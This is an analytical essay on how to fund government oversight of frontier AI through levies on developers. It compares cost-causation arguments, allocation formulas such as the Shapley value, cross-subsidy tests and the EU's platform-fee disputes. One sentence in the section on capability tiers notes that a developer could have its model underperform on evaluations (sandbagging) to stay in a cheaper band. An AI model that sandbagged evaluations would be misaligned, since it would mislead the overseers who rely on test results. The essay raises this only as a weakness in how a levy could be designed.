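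Coase's other main example gives a reason not to make developers pay for everything. A railway's engines throw sparks that burn crops beside the line. A second daily train would provide services worth $100 a year, but it would cost $50 to run and burn another $60 of crops, so it is better not to run it. Making the railway pay for the crops would stop the train, but Coase pointed out that it would also change how farmers behave. A farmer who will receive the full market price for burnt crops has no reason to avoid planting beside the track, so more crops burn.

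A legislature that can charge developers the whole cost of oversight has a reason to require more of it than is worthwhile. Suppose an extra round of tests would cost $2 million and prevent expected harm worth $1 million. If taxpayers had to fund the tests, they would lose $1 million and might refuse. If developers pay, the public gets the $1 million benefit for free. Having taxpayers cover a fifth of the cost would not solve this, because they would pay $0.4 million for a $1 million benefit. Refusing would make sense for them only if their share exceeded half. A limit on the overseer's budget would probably control this better than a small public contribution.

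### The legislature's decision

Developers could also argue that the government created the expense by choosing to test their models. Environmental policy addresses this objection through the polluter-pays principle, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1972. Under this principle, the polluter bears the expense of measures "decided by public authorities" to keep the environment in an acceptable state. A polluter therefore cannot avoid paying on the grounds that a government chose the measures.

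According to the OECD's *The Polluter-Pays Principle as It Relates to International Trade* (2002), the polluter-pays principle began mainly as a rule against subsidies. Governments feared that taxpayer-funded pollution controls would give one country's factories an unfair advantage over foreign competitors. The original version required polluters only to bear the cost of meeting pollution standards, not to make payments to anyone else.

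Under the polluter-pays principle, free government testing looks like a subsidy, at least if the law requires developers to have their models tested, because they would otherwise have to do the work themselves or pay a private firm to do it. The principle is less clear about who should pay for the rest of an overseer's budget. Some versions make polluters pay for government surveillance and inspection, while others cover only the prevention and control of pollution. The OECD also records that some people read the narrower version to mean that a polluter who meets the standards owes nothing more.

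The complaint about government choice is still partly right about the size of the bill. A developer's decision to train a model may make a test necessary, but the overseer decides how long the test lasts and how many specialists take part. The Australian Government's Charging Policy therefore limits regulatory charges to efficient costs, meaning the least an agency needs to spend to do the job. It gives "gold plating", or buying unnecessarily large or sophisticated assets, as an example of inefficient spending. The rule is sensible, but the efficient cost of testing a frontier model would be hard to determine because there are few overseers to compare and their methods are still changing.

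Coase also questioned whether governments should always regulate, because he thought the cost would often exceed the gain. If an oversight programme is not worth its cost, the government should close it, whoever is paying. Cost causation can assign the cost of a worthwhile programme but cannot show that the programme is worthwhile.

### A service nobody ordered

Utility charges also work as prices. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the British government's rulebook for public spending, defends charges partly because they discourage waste by reminding consumers that services have real costs. This reasoning assumes that the payer can use less of the service, as a household can by turning off its heating. It does not apply to safety tests, because a developer cannot ask for a shorter one.

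The Australian Government's Charging Framework distinguishes commercial activities, which customers can usually decline, from regulatory ones. The government can charge for both, because its criterion is whether an identifiable person or group creates the demand for the activity. A developer creates demand for a safety test when it decides to train a model above a known threshold, even if it would rather avoid the test. This reasoning works fairly well for charges that depend on what a developer trains or releases. It is weaker for a levy on revenue, because a company that trained nothing new all year would still owe its share.

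Britain's Managing Public Money says a compulsory levy may be justified in the wider public interest, even though those who pay it get no direct service in return. A minister could therefore defend an AI levy without settling who caused the cost. The same chapter says that a levy should recover full costs, and that a regulator's charge can cover issuing a licence and supervising the licence-holder afterwards.

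Developers that must pay an overseer cannot take their business elsewhere if they are dissatisfied, so the overseer still lacks a check that most suppliers face. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an opt-in fee to finance accredited auditors and a federal clearinghouse to assign them to jobs. An opt-in fee avoids the objection about compulsion. But unless the companies that join get something valuable in return, those most in need of an audit may stay out, leaving the others to pay for audit methods that the whole industry needs.

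### What the public gains

If the public gains most from safer AI, the beneficiary-pays principle seems to favour funding oversight from general taxation. Official practice gives this view some support. The Australian Government's Cost Recovery Policy lists defence, national security, law enforcement and general policy development among the activities for which charging is usually inappropriate. Using classified intelligence to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is close to national security work.

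But whether testing counts as a benefit to the public depends on what the public was already entitled to. When a factory stops emptying waste into a river, the people downstream are better off, yet few people would charge them for it. Testing gives the public only what it is owed if people are entitled not to be exposed to a developer's risks, but it is a favour to them if developers are entitled to release whatever they like. In the chimney case, the judges had to decide who had which rights before they could say who caused the smoke. Cost causation requires the same decision, which is not an accounting question.

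Since 1992, American law has required drug companies to pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a model for AI. The comparison works best where the law forbids releasing a model without approval, because the developer then needs the review. If the developer can release its model whatever the result, it gets much less for its fee.

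Developers also do not have to bear the final burden of a levy. Under the OECD's 1972 definition, the cost of pollution control should be reflected in the price of the goods that cause pollution, so customers may pay part of it. Kalkar and colleagues want companies to bear the cost of verification "rather than end users", but no levy can guarantee this, because developers set their own prices. The effect on users would be small. If OpenAI alone paid the whole $28 million pool in the earlier five-developer example, the charge would be about 0.14 per cent of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it passed in 2025.

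The case for charging taxpayers is still stronger when the government is the main user of the work. If an overseer briefs ministers on the pace of AI progress, it does so because the ministers asked. Developers' activity is only the subject of the briefing, as crime is the subject of police statistics.

### Other contributors to the risk

Developers are one of several groups involved in making and using AI models. Chip makers and cloud providers supply the computing power, other companies build products on the models, and criminals misuse the models. The European Commission's 1975 definition of a polluter covers anyone who directly or indirectly damages the environment or creates the conditions for damage. An equivalent definition for AI would cover all of these groups.

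The Commission dealt with this by allowing governments to charge wherever in the chain charging is easiest to administer and does most to improve the environment. With waste, for example, the polluter might be the company that made the product rather than the person who threw it away. The OECD notes that this choice is based on efficiency and convenience, not fairness.

Frontier developers control what a model can do, which is a stronger reason to charge them than convenience. They are convenient to charge because there are few of them, as both *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) point out, but convenience alone might favour charging the makers of advanced chips, who are also few. A chip maker does not decide whether a model will answer questions about pathogens. It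 may be more useful as an enforcer, since governments could make access to the newest chips depend on a developer's joining the oversight scheme, as the first of those two papers suggests.

Developers can be charged for oversight while criminals remain liable for the harm they cause. The Commission separated the duty to pay for prevention from liability for damage, so one party can pay for the controls and another can compensate the victims. Under the same approach, a developer would help pay for testing whether its model can assist a hacker, and a hacker who used the model would still be liable for the attack.

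The cost-causation argument works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers often cannot monitor use, and users can remove the safeguards with little computing power. The developer still decides whether to release the model, so charging the developer for tests before release is reasonable. The case for charging for years of monitoring afterwards is weaker, although one could answer that the developer knowingly gave up control.

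The companies that deploy AI are the hardest to leave out. Kalkar and colleagues observe that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that only the screening may need independent evaluation. An employer that uses the model for screening causes the cost of that evaluation, and the developer may not know the model is being used this way. Kalkar and colleagues would have such companies contribute to the fund as the market for verification grows.

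### Shared costs

Suppose the shared test for loss of control costs $5 million to develop. If one of the five developers closed, the overseer would save nothing, and the same is true of each of the others. Taken one at a time, the five developers cause none of the cost, but if all five closed, the $5 million would no longer be necessary. (The figures are again illustrative, and they ignore foreign developers.)

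The objection that joint costs have no single cause is therefore correct, but it does not show that taxpayers should pay them. The developers cause the cost as a group, so cost causation supports charging them as a group. It gives much less help in dividing the $5 million among the five developers, because any division that recovers the full amount will charge at least one of them for a cost that would have arisen without that developer.

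Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, draw a similar distinction between enforcement costs that rise with the number of people who commit harmful acts and those that do not. The best fine includes the first kind and is not directly affected by the second. A levy is not a fine, but part of this reasoning applies to both. If a charge is meant to make developers consider the costs of their decisions, it should include the costs that change with those decisions, which include direct costs but not most joint and standby costs. Charging developers for a fixed team of investigators may be fair, but it gives them little information about the effect of training one more model.

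The Australian Government allows an agency to charge a levy for costs it can trace only to a group, if it divides them using a proxy that reasonably reflects the effort each member causes. Under the government's Charging Policy, a charge may count as taxation revenue if it does not reflect that effort or if a third party pays it. Billing domestic developers for the study of foreign models would be charging a third party.

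There is also a reasonable case for public funding. Under a 1974 OECD recommendation, aid for experiments with new pollution-control technologies may be compatible with the polluter-pays principle. Methods for testing AI are at a similar early stage, so a government could fund work on them and still require AI developers to pay for the tests.

### Keeping the charge to cost

The claim that a levy takes no more than the costs developers cause depends on how well the overseer keeps its accounts. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) reports that, among the British services it examined, those aiming to recover their full cost recovered an average of 88 per cent of it in 2023–24. Four out of seven services met their targets. Departments took an average of 63 weeks to change a fee, and only one of the seven services had reduced its fees in the previous ten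 years.

On these figures, taxpayers are more likely than fee payers to lose from inaccurate charges. But the average could hide overcharging in some services, and none of the public bodies met all the Treasury's disclosure requirements, which makes overcharging harder to spot. A 63-week delay would matter more for AI than for most services, because a developer can release several models in that time. A fee based on the work needed to test last year's model might be far too high or too low for this year's.

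An overseer must also measure its costs before it can limit a charge to them. HM Treasury's *Service Level Costing & Income* (2026), a letter to the officials responsible for departments' spending, says that knowing the full cost of a service is essential to setting fees lawfully. DSIT and NIST publish only a total for each institute, and would need a breakdown by activity before charging developers.

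Even if the total is accurate, individual developers may pay too much. According to Managing Public Money, charging large businesses more than small ones is a cross-subsidy if the service costs the same to provide, and such charges normally count as taxes. In the five-developer example, developer A paid $8 million towards shared costs and developer E paid $1 million, based on their revenue. These charges would be hard to justify as limited to cost unless A's greater revenue came with more oversight work.

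### Which costs fit

The case for charging developers is strongest when oversight spending results from a decision that one developer made and could have made differently. It weakens as the oversight work becomes more general or as other people's decisions account for more of it.

| Spending | Fit with developer causation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a particular model | Good | The developer chose to train it, and the work varies with that choice |
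| Retesting after a developer's changes or failures | Good | The developer could have avoided some of the work |
| Shared test methods | Good for the group, poor for any one developer | The cost is the same for one developer as for five |
| Standby investigators | Good for the group, if they handle only frontier-model incidents | Readiness does not depend on any one model |
| Evaluating a particular use of a model | Poor | The deploying company chose the use |
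| Studying foreign models | Poor | The domestic payers did not build them |
| Advising ministers and national security work | Poor | The government is the main user |

In a real budget, some costs would fit the cost-causation argument better than others. Kalkar and colleagues would split their fund into accounts for core verification, a protected reserve, shared methods and new entrants, public reporting, and administration. Core verification fits the argument well if the contracts cover frontier developers' own models. The reserve would pay for repeat tests and incident response, so its fit depends on whose model is involved and what went wrong.

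The account for shared methods is harder to judge because it also includes grants for training evaluators and for organisations entering the market. Frontier developers would be paying to train people who may later work for hospitals, schools and employers. It is also doubtful whether developers cause the cost of public reporting. Managing Public Money allows public bodies to give information away in the public interest, and a report to citizens on the industry as a whole seems to qualify. Reports that developers need before they can release a model are closer to a direct cost.

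Administrative costs should be divided in proportion to the work they support. If an overseer's staff spend 60 per cent of their time on domestic frontier developers and 40 per cent advising ministers, the levy should cover about 60 per cent of the rent.

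## Formulas for dividing the bill

Once an overseer has decided which costs developers should bear, it has to work out how much each developer owes. Timesheets show the direct costs, but the rest must be divided using an allocator. Akhmetov, Popov and Primbet (2023), in *Guidelines on Determining the Process for Allocating Costs Among Customer Classes*, list the qualities utility regulators should look for in an allocator. It should be linked to what caused the spending, rest on auditable records, favour nobody, stay stable while the service stays the same, and give every user the same cost per unit. AI developers would supply many of the figures themselves, so an overseer should also consider how easily a developer could lower its bill without reducing the work it causes.

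Suppose there are three developers, A, B and C (all figures are illustrative). The overseer's core office costs $12 million a year if there is any developer to oversee. The overseer also needs a specialised laboratory, costing $24 million a year, if A or B is present, but C's models are not capable enough to require it. Direct costs are $12 million for A, $6 million for B and $3 million for C, so the total is $57 million. A earns $40 billion a year from AI, B earns $50 billion and C earns $10 billion.

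### Equal shares

The simplest formula charges each developer $19 million and needs no data except a list of payers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chose equal shares for its levy on technology companies with "strategic market status", meaning those it has found to have entrenched power in a digital activity. In *The SMS Levy Rules consultation* (2025), it argued that equal shares were the easiest to predict and administer. It also pointed out that only companies with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can receive the status, so all the payers can afford the same bill.

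That second reason may not apply to AI developers. For a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, $19 million would be 3.8 per cent of revenue. Equal shares work best when the payers are alike. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) divides the annual fee for power reactors equally among 95 reactors, at $5.554 million each.

Developers could lower their bills by merging. If A and B merged, their combined charge would fall from $38 million to $28.5 million and C's would rise by $9.5 million, even though the overseer would have the same models to test.

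### Revenue

Dividing the whole $57 million in proportion to AI revenue gives A a bill of $22.8 million, B $28.5 million and C $5.7 million. Company accounts report total revenue but often do not show how much comes from AI. If a company adds an AI assistant to a $30 office-software subscription, it could plausibly attribute $3 or $15 of the price to AI. A company that uses its own model to sell more advertising might report no AI revenue from that use.

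The CMA rejected turnover as the basis for the levy, partly because the right measure would be complicated to define and partly because it did not expect a firm's revenue to match the amount of work the firm creates. Companies that commented on the plan mostly agreed. According to the summary of responses to *The SMS Levy Rules* (2025), they noted that revenue may come from outside the UK or from products the regime does not cover.

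AI revenue can also change quickly. If A's revenue doubled to $80 billion while the others' stayed the same, its bill would rise from $22.8 million to $32.6 million. An overseer using the previous year's accounts would charge A too little and the others too much.

### Training compute and number of models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Charging by compute ties the levy to the training decision that makes oversight necessary, but the work of oversight does not grow in proportion to compute. If developer A used 2 × 10^26 operations and developer B used 2 × 10^27, B would owe ten times as much as A, although evaluators might run much the same tests on both models.

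The overseer would need developers' training logs, or an estimate of compute based on the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. A developer could report only the final training run and leave out earlier experiments. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can make the small model more capable than expected from its own training compute.

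Outside estimates are also open to dispute. The EU charges the largest online platforms supervisory fees under the Digital Services Act, which regulates such platforms, and the fees depend on their number of users. The European Commission estimated user numbers for the 2023 fees with the help of two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, according to the EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission should have set out its counting method in a delegated act, a form of EU legislation, according to SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees*.

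Models are easier to count, but someone has to define what counts as a separate model. Suppose A has four models, B has two and C has one. Each model then costs its developer $8.1 million, and A owes $32.6 million. If A persuades the overseer that two of its models are only updates, its bill falls to $22.8 million and C's rises to $11.4 million. The CMA considered a similar measure, the number of digital activities in which a firm has strategic market status. It thought this would track its costs more closely than turnover would, but that some activities would need far more work than others. A firm's bill could also depend on whether the CMA treated related activities as one or several.

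### Staff hours

An overseer can also record the hours its staff spend on each developer and charge for them at a standard rate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges most applicants $337 an hour for work such as licensing reviews and inspections. It calculates this rate by adding $361.3 million for the pay and benefits of staff who do the work, $115.3 million for programme support and $312.3 million for agency overheads, then dividing the total by 2.34 million working hours. Pay and benefits alone would come to about $154 an hour, so more than half the rate is for shared costs. The rate rose from $318 in 2025, mainly because the agency expected to have about 121 fewer staff doing direct work and so spread its overheads over fewer hours.

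The CMA calculates its total levy by using timesheets to work out staff costs, then adding a percentage for overheads. That percentage was 51.32% in 2024/25, so £5 million of staff time would add about £2.6 million in overheads. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in its *CMA Levies Consultation Response* (2025) that this rate is the part of the levy most likely to make companies pay for the CMA's other work.

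If A, B and C paid for everything in proportion to their direct costs, they would owe $32.6 million, $16.3 million and $8.1 million, and C would pay $3.4 million towards a laboratory it does not need. Akhmetov and colleagues warn that dividing many kinds of indirect cost by a single measure tends to be inaccurate. They describe activity-based costing, which groups costs by activity and finds what drives each one. They note that labour hours suit labour-intensive work, while machine hours suit work that depends on equipment. An overseer that runs automated tests on rented chips for days at a time might therefore charge for chip-hours as well as staff hours.

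Developers cannot easily falsify hours that the overseer records, but they can reduce the total by giving testers less access or answering fewer questions, which would make the tests worse. The overseer has little reason to work quickly if it can bill for every hour.

### Capability tiers and risk scores

A tiered levy puts developers into a few bands and charges everyone in a band the same amount. The nuclear regulator does something like this with fuel plants. It gives each type of plant one score for the safety work it requires and another for safeguards, the work of keeping nuclear material secure and accounted for. The two plants that handle highly enriched uranium have a combined safety score of 88 out of 189, so they pay that share of the $12.2 million safety cost, or about $2.8 million each. The same method gives a safeguards charge of about $2.9 million each. With a small charge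 for radioactive waste, each plant's fee is $5.827 million, about three times what a plant handling low-enriched uranium pays.

For AI, the overseer could base the bands on its evaluation results. A developer near a boundary would then have a reason to make its model do badly on the test, a practice known as sandbagging, and evaluators may struggle to detect it. A small improvement could also multiply C's charge by moving it into the higher band.

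A levy based on a risk score can rise gradually with risk. The European Central Bank (ECB) charges larger and riskier banks more for supervision. An AI score might combine a model's capabilities with the developer's safeguards, its protection against theft and its record of incidents. Under cost causation, the score should predict how much work a developer creates for the regulator, whether or not it also encourages developers to be careful. One response to the CMA's consultation asked for firms' shares of the levy to reflect their history of evading regulation, which would make the levy more like a fine. Counting incidents also gives developers a reason not to report them.

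### The Shapley value

C pays for part of the laboratory if the bill is divided equally, by revenue or by staff hours. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this by using the cost of overseeing each possible group of developers. The formula treats developers as arriving one at a time, each paying whatever its arrival adds to the total. The first to arrive pays for the core office, and the first of A and B to arrive pays for the laboratory. Since no order is more correct than the others, the formula averages each developer's payment over all possible orders.

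| Order of arrival | A pays ($m) | B pays ($m) | C pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 42 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 42 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 36 | 6 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 30 | 15 |
| Average | 28 | 22 | 7 |

The general formula gives the charge for developer i:

charge(i) = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [cost(S) − cost(S without i)]

The sum runs over every group S that includes i, where s is the number of developers in S and n is the number overall. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to that number, and 0! is 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the other members of S arrive first and i arrives next. For C, the group of C alone contributes 1/3 × $15 million, the two groups pairing C with A or B contribute 1/6 × $3 million each, and the full group contributes 1/3 × $3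 million, for a total of $7 million.

The formula is the only one that satisfies three conditions set out in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. The parties responsible for the cost must together pay all of it, and a party's charge must not depend on its name. For two sets of costs, calculating the charges separately and adding them must give the same result as calculating them together.

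When each facility has a fixed cost and a known list of users, the third condition allows the overseer to take a shortcut and split the cost of each facility equally among the developers that need it. A, B and C each pay $4 million for the core office, A and B each pay $12 million for the laboratory, and all three pay their own direct costs.

Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found a similar shortcut for airport runways. A runway has to be long enough for the largest aircraft, and smaller ones can then use it at no extra cost. Under a rule that others had already proposed for landing charges, all aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, and only those that need each later stretch share its cost. Littlechild and Owen showed that this rule gives the Shapley value. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, notes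 that people often come up with the rule when they first hear the problem.

Other rules are also defensible. Suppose four airlines need runways costing $2 million, $3 million, $6 million and $7 million, the numbers in one of Thomson's examples. The airport builds the $7 million runway, and the airlines could divide its cost in several ways.

| Rule | Airline 1 ($m) | Airline 2 ($m) | Airline 3 ($m) | Airline 4 ($m) |
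|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share each stretch equally (Shapley value) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Make payments as equal as possible | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Make savings as equal as possible | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

An airline's savings are what its own runway would have cost minus what it pays. Under all three rules, no group of airlines pays more than it would for a runway of its own. Anyone who prefers the Shapley value therefore needs another reason, such as the conditions that lead to it. In *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, Dubey (1982) showed that the Shapley value is also the only rule that meets a list of natural requirements for sharing runway costs.

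*Cost-sharing in Parking Games* (2023) explains that, without a shortcut, the calculation needs a cost for every possible group. That means 31 groups for five developers and more than a million for twenty. There are few enough frontier developers to make the arithmetic manageable, but estimating the cost of groups that have never existed is harder. C could argue that a $6 million core office would be enough if it were the only developer. If the overseer agreed, C's bill would fall from $7 million to $5 million, and A and B would each pay $1 million more. A merger would also change the bills. If A and B became one company, they would pay $6 million for the core office instead of a combined $8 million.

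### Why the bills differ

| Formula | A ($m) | B ($m) | C ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 19.00 | 19.00 | 19.00 |
| AI revenue | 22.80 | 28.50 | 5.70 |
| Direct billing, with joint costs by AI revenue | 26.40 | 24.00 | 6.60 |
| Shapley value | 28.00 | 22.00 | 7.00 |
| Revenue, counting B's whole corporate group | 5.07 | 50.67 | 1.27 |

B pays the most when the overseer divides the whole bill by AI revenue, because it sells the most. When the overseer bills direct costs to the developer that caused them, A pays the most, because testing its models costs twice as much as testing B's. The third and fourth formulas give similar bills although they treat the joint costs differently. Dividing the joint costs by AI revenue charges C $1.2 million for the core office and $2.4 million for the laboratory, while the Shapley value charges it $4 million for the core office and nothing for the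 laboratory.

The last row uses the same formula as the second, except that it counts all $400 billion earned by the corporate group that owns B. This change moves $22.2 million of the $57 million onto B. Switching between any two of the first four formulas moves at most $13.3 million, between equal shares and AI revenue. Under the last formula, A pays less than half the cost of testing its own models, and C also pays less than its direct cost, which suggests a cross-subsidy.

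The effect is so large because B's group earns forty times as much as C, while the developers' AI revenues differ by at most a factor of five. Most of the extra $350 billion comes from businesses that create no work for the overseer. Billing direct costs separately would help, but B would still pay $38 million instead of $24 million if joint costs were divided by group revenue. The phrase "pro rata shares" in New York's law does not identify what the shares should be proportional to.

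Auditors already check group revenue, and a company cannot reduce it by attributing AI sales to another subsidiary. It also captures the benefit a company gets from using AI in its own products without selling it separately. But it is much less closely connected to the cost of oversight, and the payers are likely to challenge it. CCIA told the CMA to avoid global turnover in general. In March 2026 the EU published details of court actions by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat against their Digital Services Act fees. Their objections include the use of group-wide profit, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

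Bank supervision offers a compromise. Banking groups can lower their ECB fees by excluding the assets of subsidiaries in countries outside its supervision scheme, but they have to do the extra calculation. An AI overseer could similarly start from group revenue and let companies deduct whatever they can prove is unrelated to AI. Where it knows which developers need each facility, it could split the costs among them instead of using revenue.

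### Minimum charges and caps

A minimum charge ensures that small payers contribute something to the fixed costs. The ECB charges every bank a minimum amount and recovers the rest of its supervisory costs through the variable charge. It halves the minimum for the smaller banks it supervises less directly if they have assets of €1 billion or less. If A, B and C each paid a $2 million minimum and the overseer divided the other $51 million by AI revenue, C's bill would rise from $5.7 million to $7.1 million.

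If a levy caps each company's fee, somebody else has to pay the excess. The EU limits each platform's fee to 0.05 per cent of its global profit in the previous year, TechCentral.ie reports. Meta and TikTok argued that the method burdened profitable companies and exempted loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. Under a similar cap, a loss-making AI developer could owe nothing, no matter how much testing its models needed.

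Capping each developer's levy at a share of its revenue would avoid that problem but could still leave a shortfall. At 0.05 per cent of AI revenue, A could pay at most $20 million, B $25 million and C $5 million. The total of $50 million is $7 million less than the overseer spends. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has capped its fees for many licensing reviews since October 2026. If a review costs more than the cap for reasons that are not the applicant's fault, neither the applicant nor other licence-holders pay the difference, which presumably leaves it to taxpayers.

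### Instalments and corrections

Some regulators bill before they spend the money and others bill afterwards. The European Commission collected platform fees in 2025 to cover its costs in 2026. The ECB waits until it knows what it spent, so it charged banks for 2025 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the ECB's *Total annual fees*. Billing in advance gives an overseer money before it has to pay its staff, but the fees must be based on a forecast. An overseer that bills afterwards needs someone else to fund it until the fees arrive.

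The CMA can bill companies after it has incurred the costs because the government funds its budget and receives the levy money. Under its final *SMS Levy Rules* (2025), it normally sends one invoice by the end of November for actual costs from April to September, and another by the end of May for actual costs from October to March. If it later finds that a company has paid too much or too little, it adjusts the next invoice or, in some cases, offers a refund.

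Companies that join partway through the year pay only for the months they have strategic market status. In the CMA's example, an £18 million levy is £1.5 million a month. Firms A and B share the monthly charge for six months, C joins in the seventh and D in the eighth. A and B each pay £6.875 million, C pays £2.375 million and D pays £1.875 million. The CMA does not collect from a new firm until the appeal period has passed or the firm has lost its appeal. Until then, the existing firms keep paying their old shares, and they get credit for the excess later.

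Payers can also cover one another's unpaid bills. In its 2026 calculation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission added $4.5 million for invoices it expected to go unpaid that year and subtracted $4.6 million in late payments from earlier years, so the effect on annual fees was small. An AI overseer with only three payers would be much more exposed to nonpayment. If B withheld its $22 million Shapley charge during a dispute, the overseer would lack 39 per cent of its budget until it won the case or collected the money from A and C.

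## Cross-subsidy: the tests and the disputes

When the overseer divided the whole $57 million in proportion to group revenue, B could reasonably complain that it was subsidising A and C. Economists define cross-subsidy in a way that lets us check such a complaint.

### Two limits on a charge

The economist Gerald Faulhaber defined cross-subsidy in a 1975 article, *Cross-Subsidization: Pricing in Public Enterprises*. Under his definition, a levy is free of cross-subsidy if no payer or group of payers pays more than its stand-alone cost, which is the cost of overseeing it alone, or less than its incremental cost, which is what the overseer would save if it left. *Tests for assessing cross subsidy in Australia*, published by the ACCC, the country's competition regulator, explains that the stand-alone test identifies the source of a cross-subsidy and the incremental test identifies the recipient.

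A payer charged more than its stand-alone cost would be better off with its own overseer. If a payer is charged less than its incremental cost, the other payers would be better off without it.

In the three-developer example, overseeing C alone would require the $12 million core office and $3 million of direct costs, so C's stand-alone cost is $15 million. If C left, the overseer would save only the $3 million, because A and B would still need the office. C's charge can therefore be anything from $3 million to $15 million. The table shows the limits for every developer and pair, and what each would pay under four of the formulas.

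| Developer or pair | Incremental cost ($m) | Stand-alone cost ($m) | Equal shares ($m) | AI revenue ($m) | Shapley value ($m) | Group revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 19 | 22.8 | 28 | 5.07 |
| B | 6 | 42 | 19 | 28.5 | 22 | 50.67 |
| C | 3 | 15 | 19 | 5.7 | 7 | 1.27 |
| A and B | 42 | 54 | 38 | 51.3 | 50 | 55.73 |
| A and C | 15 | 51 | 38 | 28.5 | 35 | 6.33 |
| B and C | 9 | 45 | 38 | 34.2 | 29 | 51.93 |

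Equal shares fail because C pays $19 million, more than its stand-alone cost of $15 million. Group revenue fails because B pays $50.67 million, more than its stand-alone cost of $42 million, while A and C pay less than their incremental costs. Allocating by AI revenue or the Shapley value passes in every row, and so does billing direct costs separately and dividing the rest by AI revenue.

Under equal shares, C pays $4 million too much, and A and B together pay $4 million too little. The two amounts always match when the charges add up to the total cost, so an overseer that recovers its whole budget needs only one of the tests, as long as it applies the test to every group. *Maximizing US Postal Service Profits from Competitive Products* says the regulator of US postal prices can likewise use either test, but that there are complications when the Postal Service does not break even. An AI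 overseer that gets part of its budget from taxpayers would have the same complications. If A, B and C each paid half their Shapley charges, nobody would pay more than their stand-alone cost. But A and B together would pay $25 million, although the overseer would save $42 million without them, so taxpayers would be subsidising them.

Applying the incremental test to one payer at a time is also a mistake. Suppose A paid $12 million, B paid $6 million and C paid the remaining $39 million. A and B would each cover their own incremental cost, because if either left, the other would still need the laboratory. But C would be paying for a laboratory that it doesn't use. With five developers, an overseer would have 30 groups to check, counting each developer alone but not all five together. Faulhaber (2005), in *Cross-Subsidy Analysis with More Than Two Services*, wrote that the cross-subsidy tests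 had often been misunderstood and misapplied in the thirty years since he defined them.

The tests rule out some bad formulas but do not identify a good one. A levy based on AI revenue passes, although it charges B $5.7 million more than A, whose models cost twice as much to test. The British Treasury's definition, which depends on whether the service costs the same to provide, is stricter. Faulhaber's definition allows two developers that need identical work to pay very different amounts if the joint costs are large. A levy law that prohibits cross-subsidy should therefore specify which definition applies.

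The limits also depend on costs that nobody has observed. If the overseer accepted C's argument for a cheaper, $6 million core office, C's maximum charge would fall from $15 million to $9 million. The formulas that passed would still pass, because none charges C more than $7 million. Disputes about hypothetical costs matter more when a charge is close to the limit.

### The EU's fee for large platforms

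The EU's supervisory fee applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), each company's fee is capped based on the profit of its whole corporate group. Companies still below their caps pay whatever the capped companies do not, in proportion to their original, user-based fees. The Commission repeats this step until it has allocated the full amount. A company that made a loss pays nothing.

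The regulation justifies the limit by ability to pay, which has nothing to do with who caused the cost. Suppose C made a loss and the overseer divided C's $5.7 million AI-revenue bill between A and B. Together they would pay $57 million, $3 million more than it would cost to oversee them without C. That $3 million is the cost of testing C's own models. If A also made a loss, B would owe the full $57 million, although overseeing B alone would cost $42 million.

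The first year's fees showed how much the limit can matter. The Commission needed €45.2 million, and Bloomberg's *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023) reported that under its preliminary calculations X and Amazon would pay nothing. Alphabet and Meta together would pay about €31 million, more than two-thirds of the total. Snap confirmed that it would also pay nothing.

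The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, fined it €120 million in December 2025, and began another investigation in January 2026 into the use of the AI system Grok on the platform. Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA* reports a complaint by Meta and TikTok's owner that exempt companies may "generate a lot of work for the regulators". If X paid nothing while this work was under way, it received a cross-subsidy under Faulhaber's incremental test, however small the cost of the work was compared with the Commission's whole budget.

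Meta and TikTok won their cases on the legal form of the Commission's user-counting method, not on cross-subsidy. TikTok had also challenged the profit limit and the rule that passes unpaid amounts to other companies. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled the fee on one ground and did not rule on the others, so the question of cross-subsidy remains open.

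The court annulled the fees but accepted parts of the Commission's method. It allowed the Commission to use estimates from outside data companies, because each platform had counted its users differently and the fee depends on how platforms compare with one another. The court also left the annulled fees in force temporarily, since immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission has up to 12 months from when the judgment becomes final to fix the problem.

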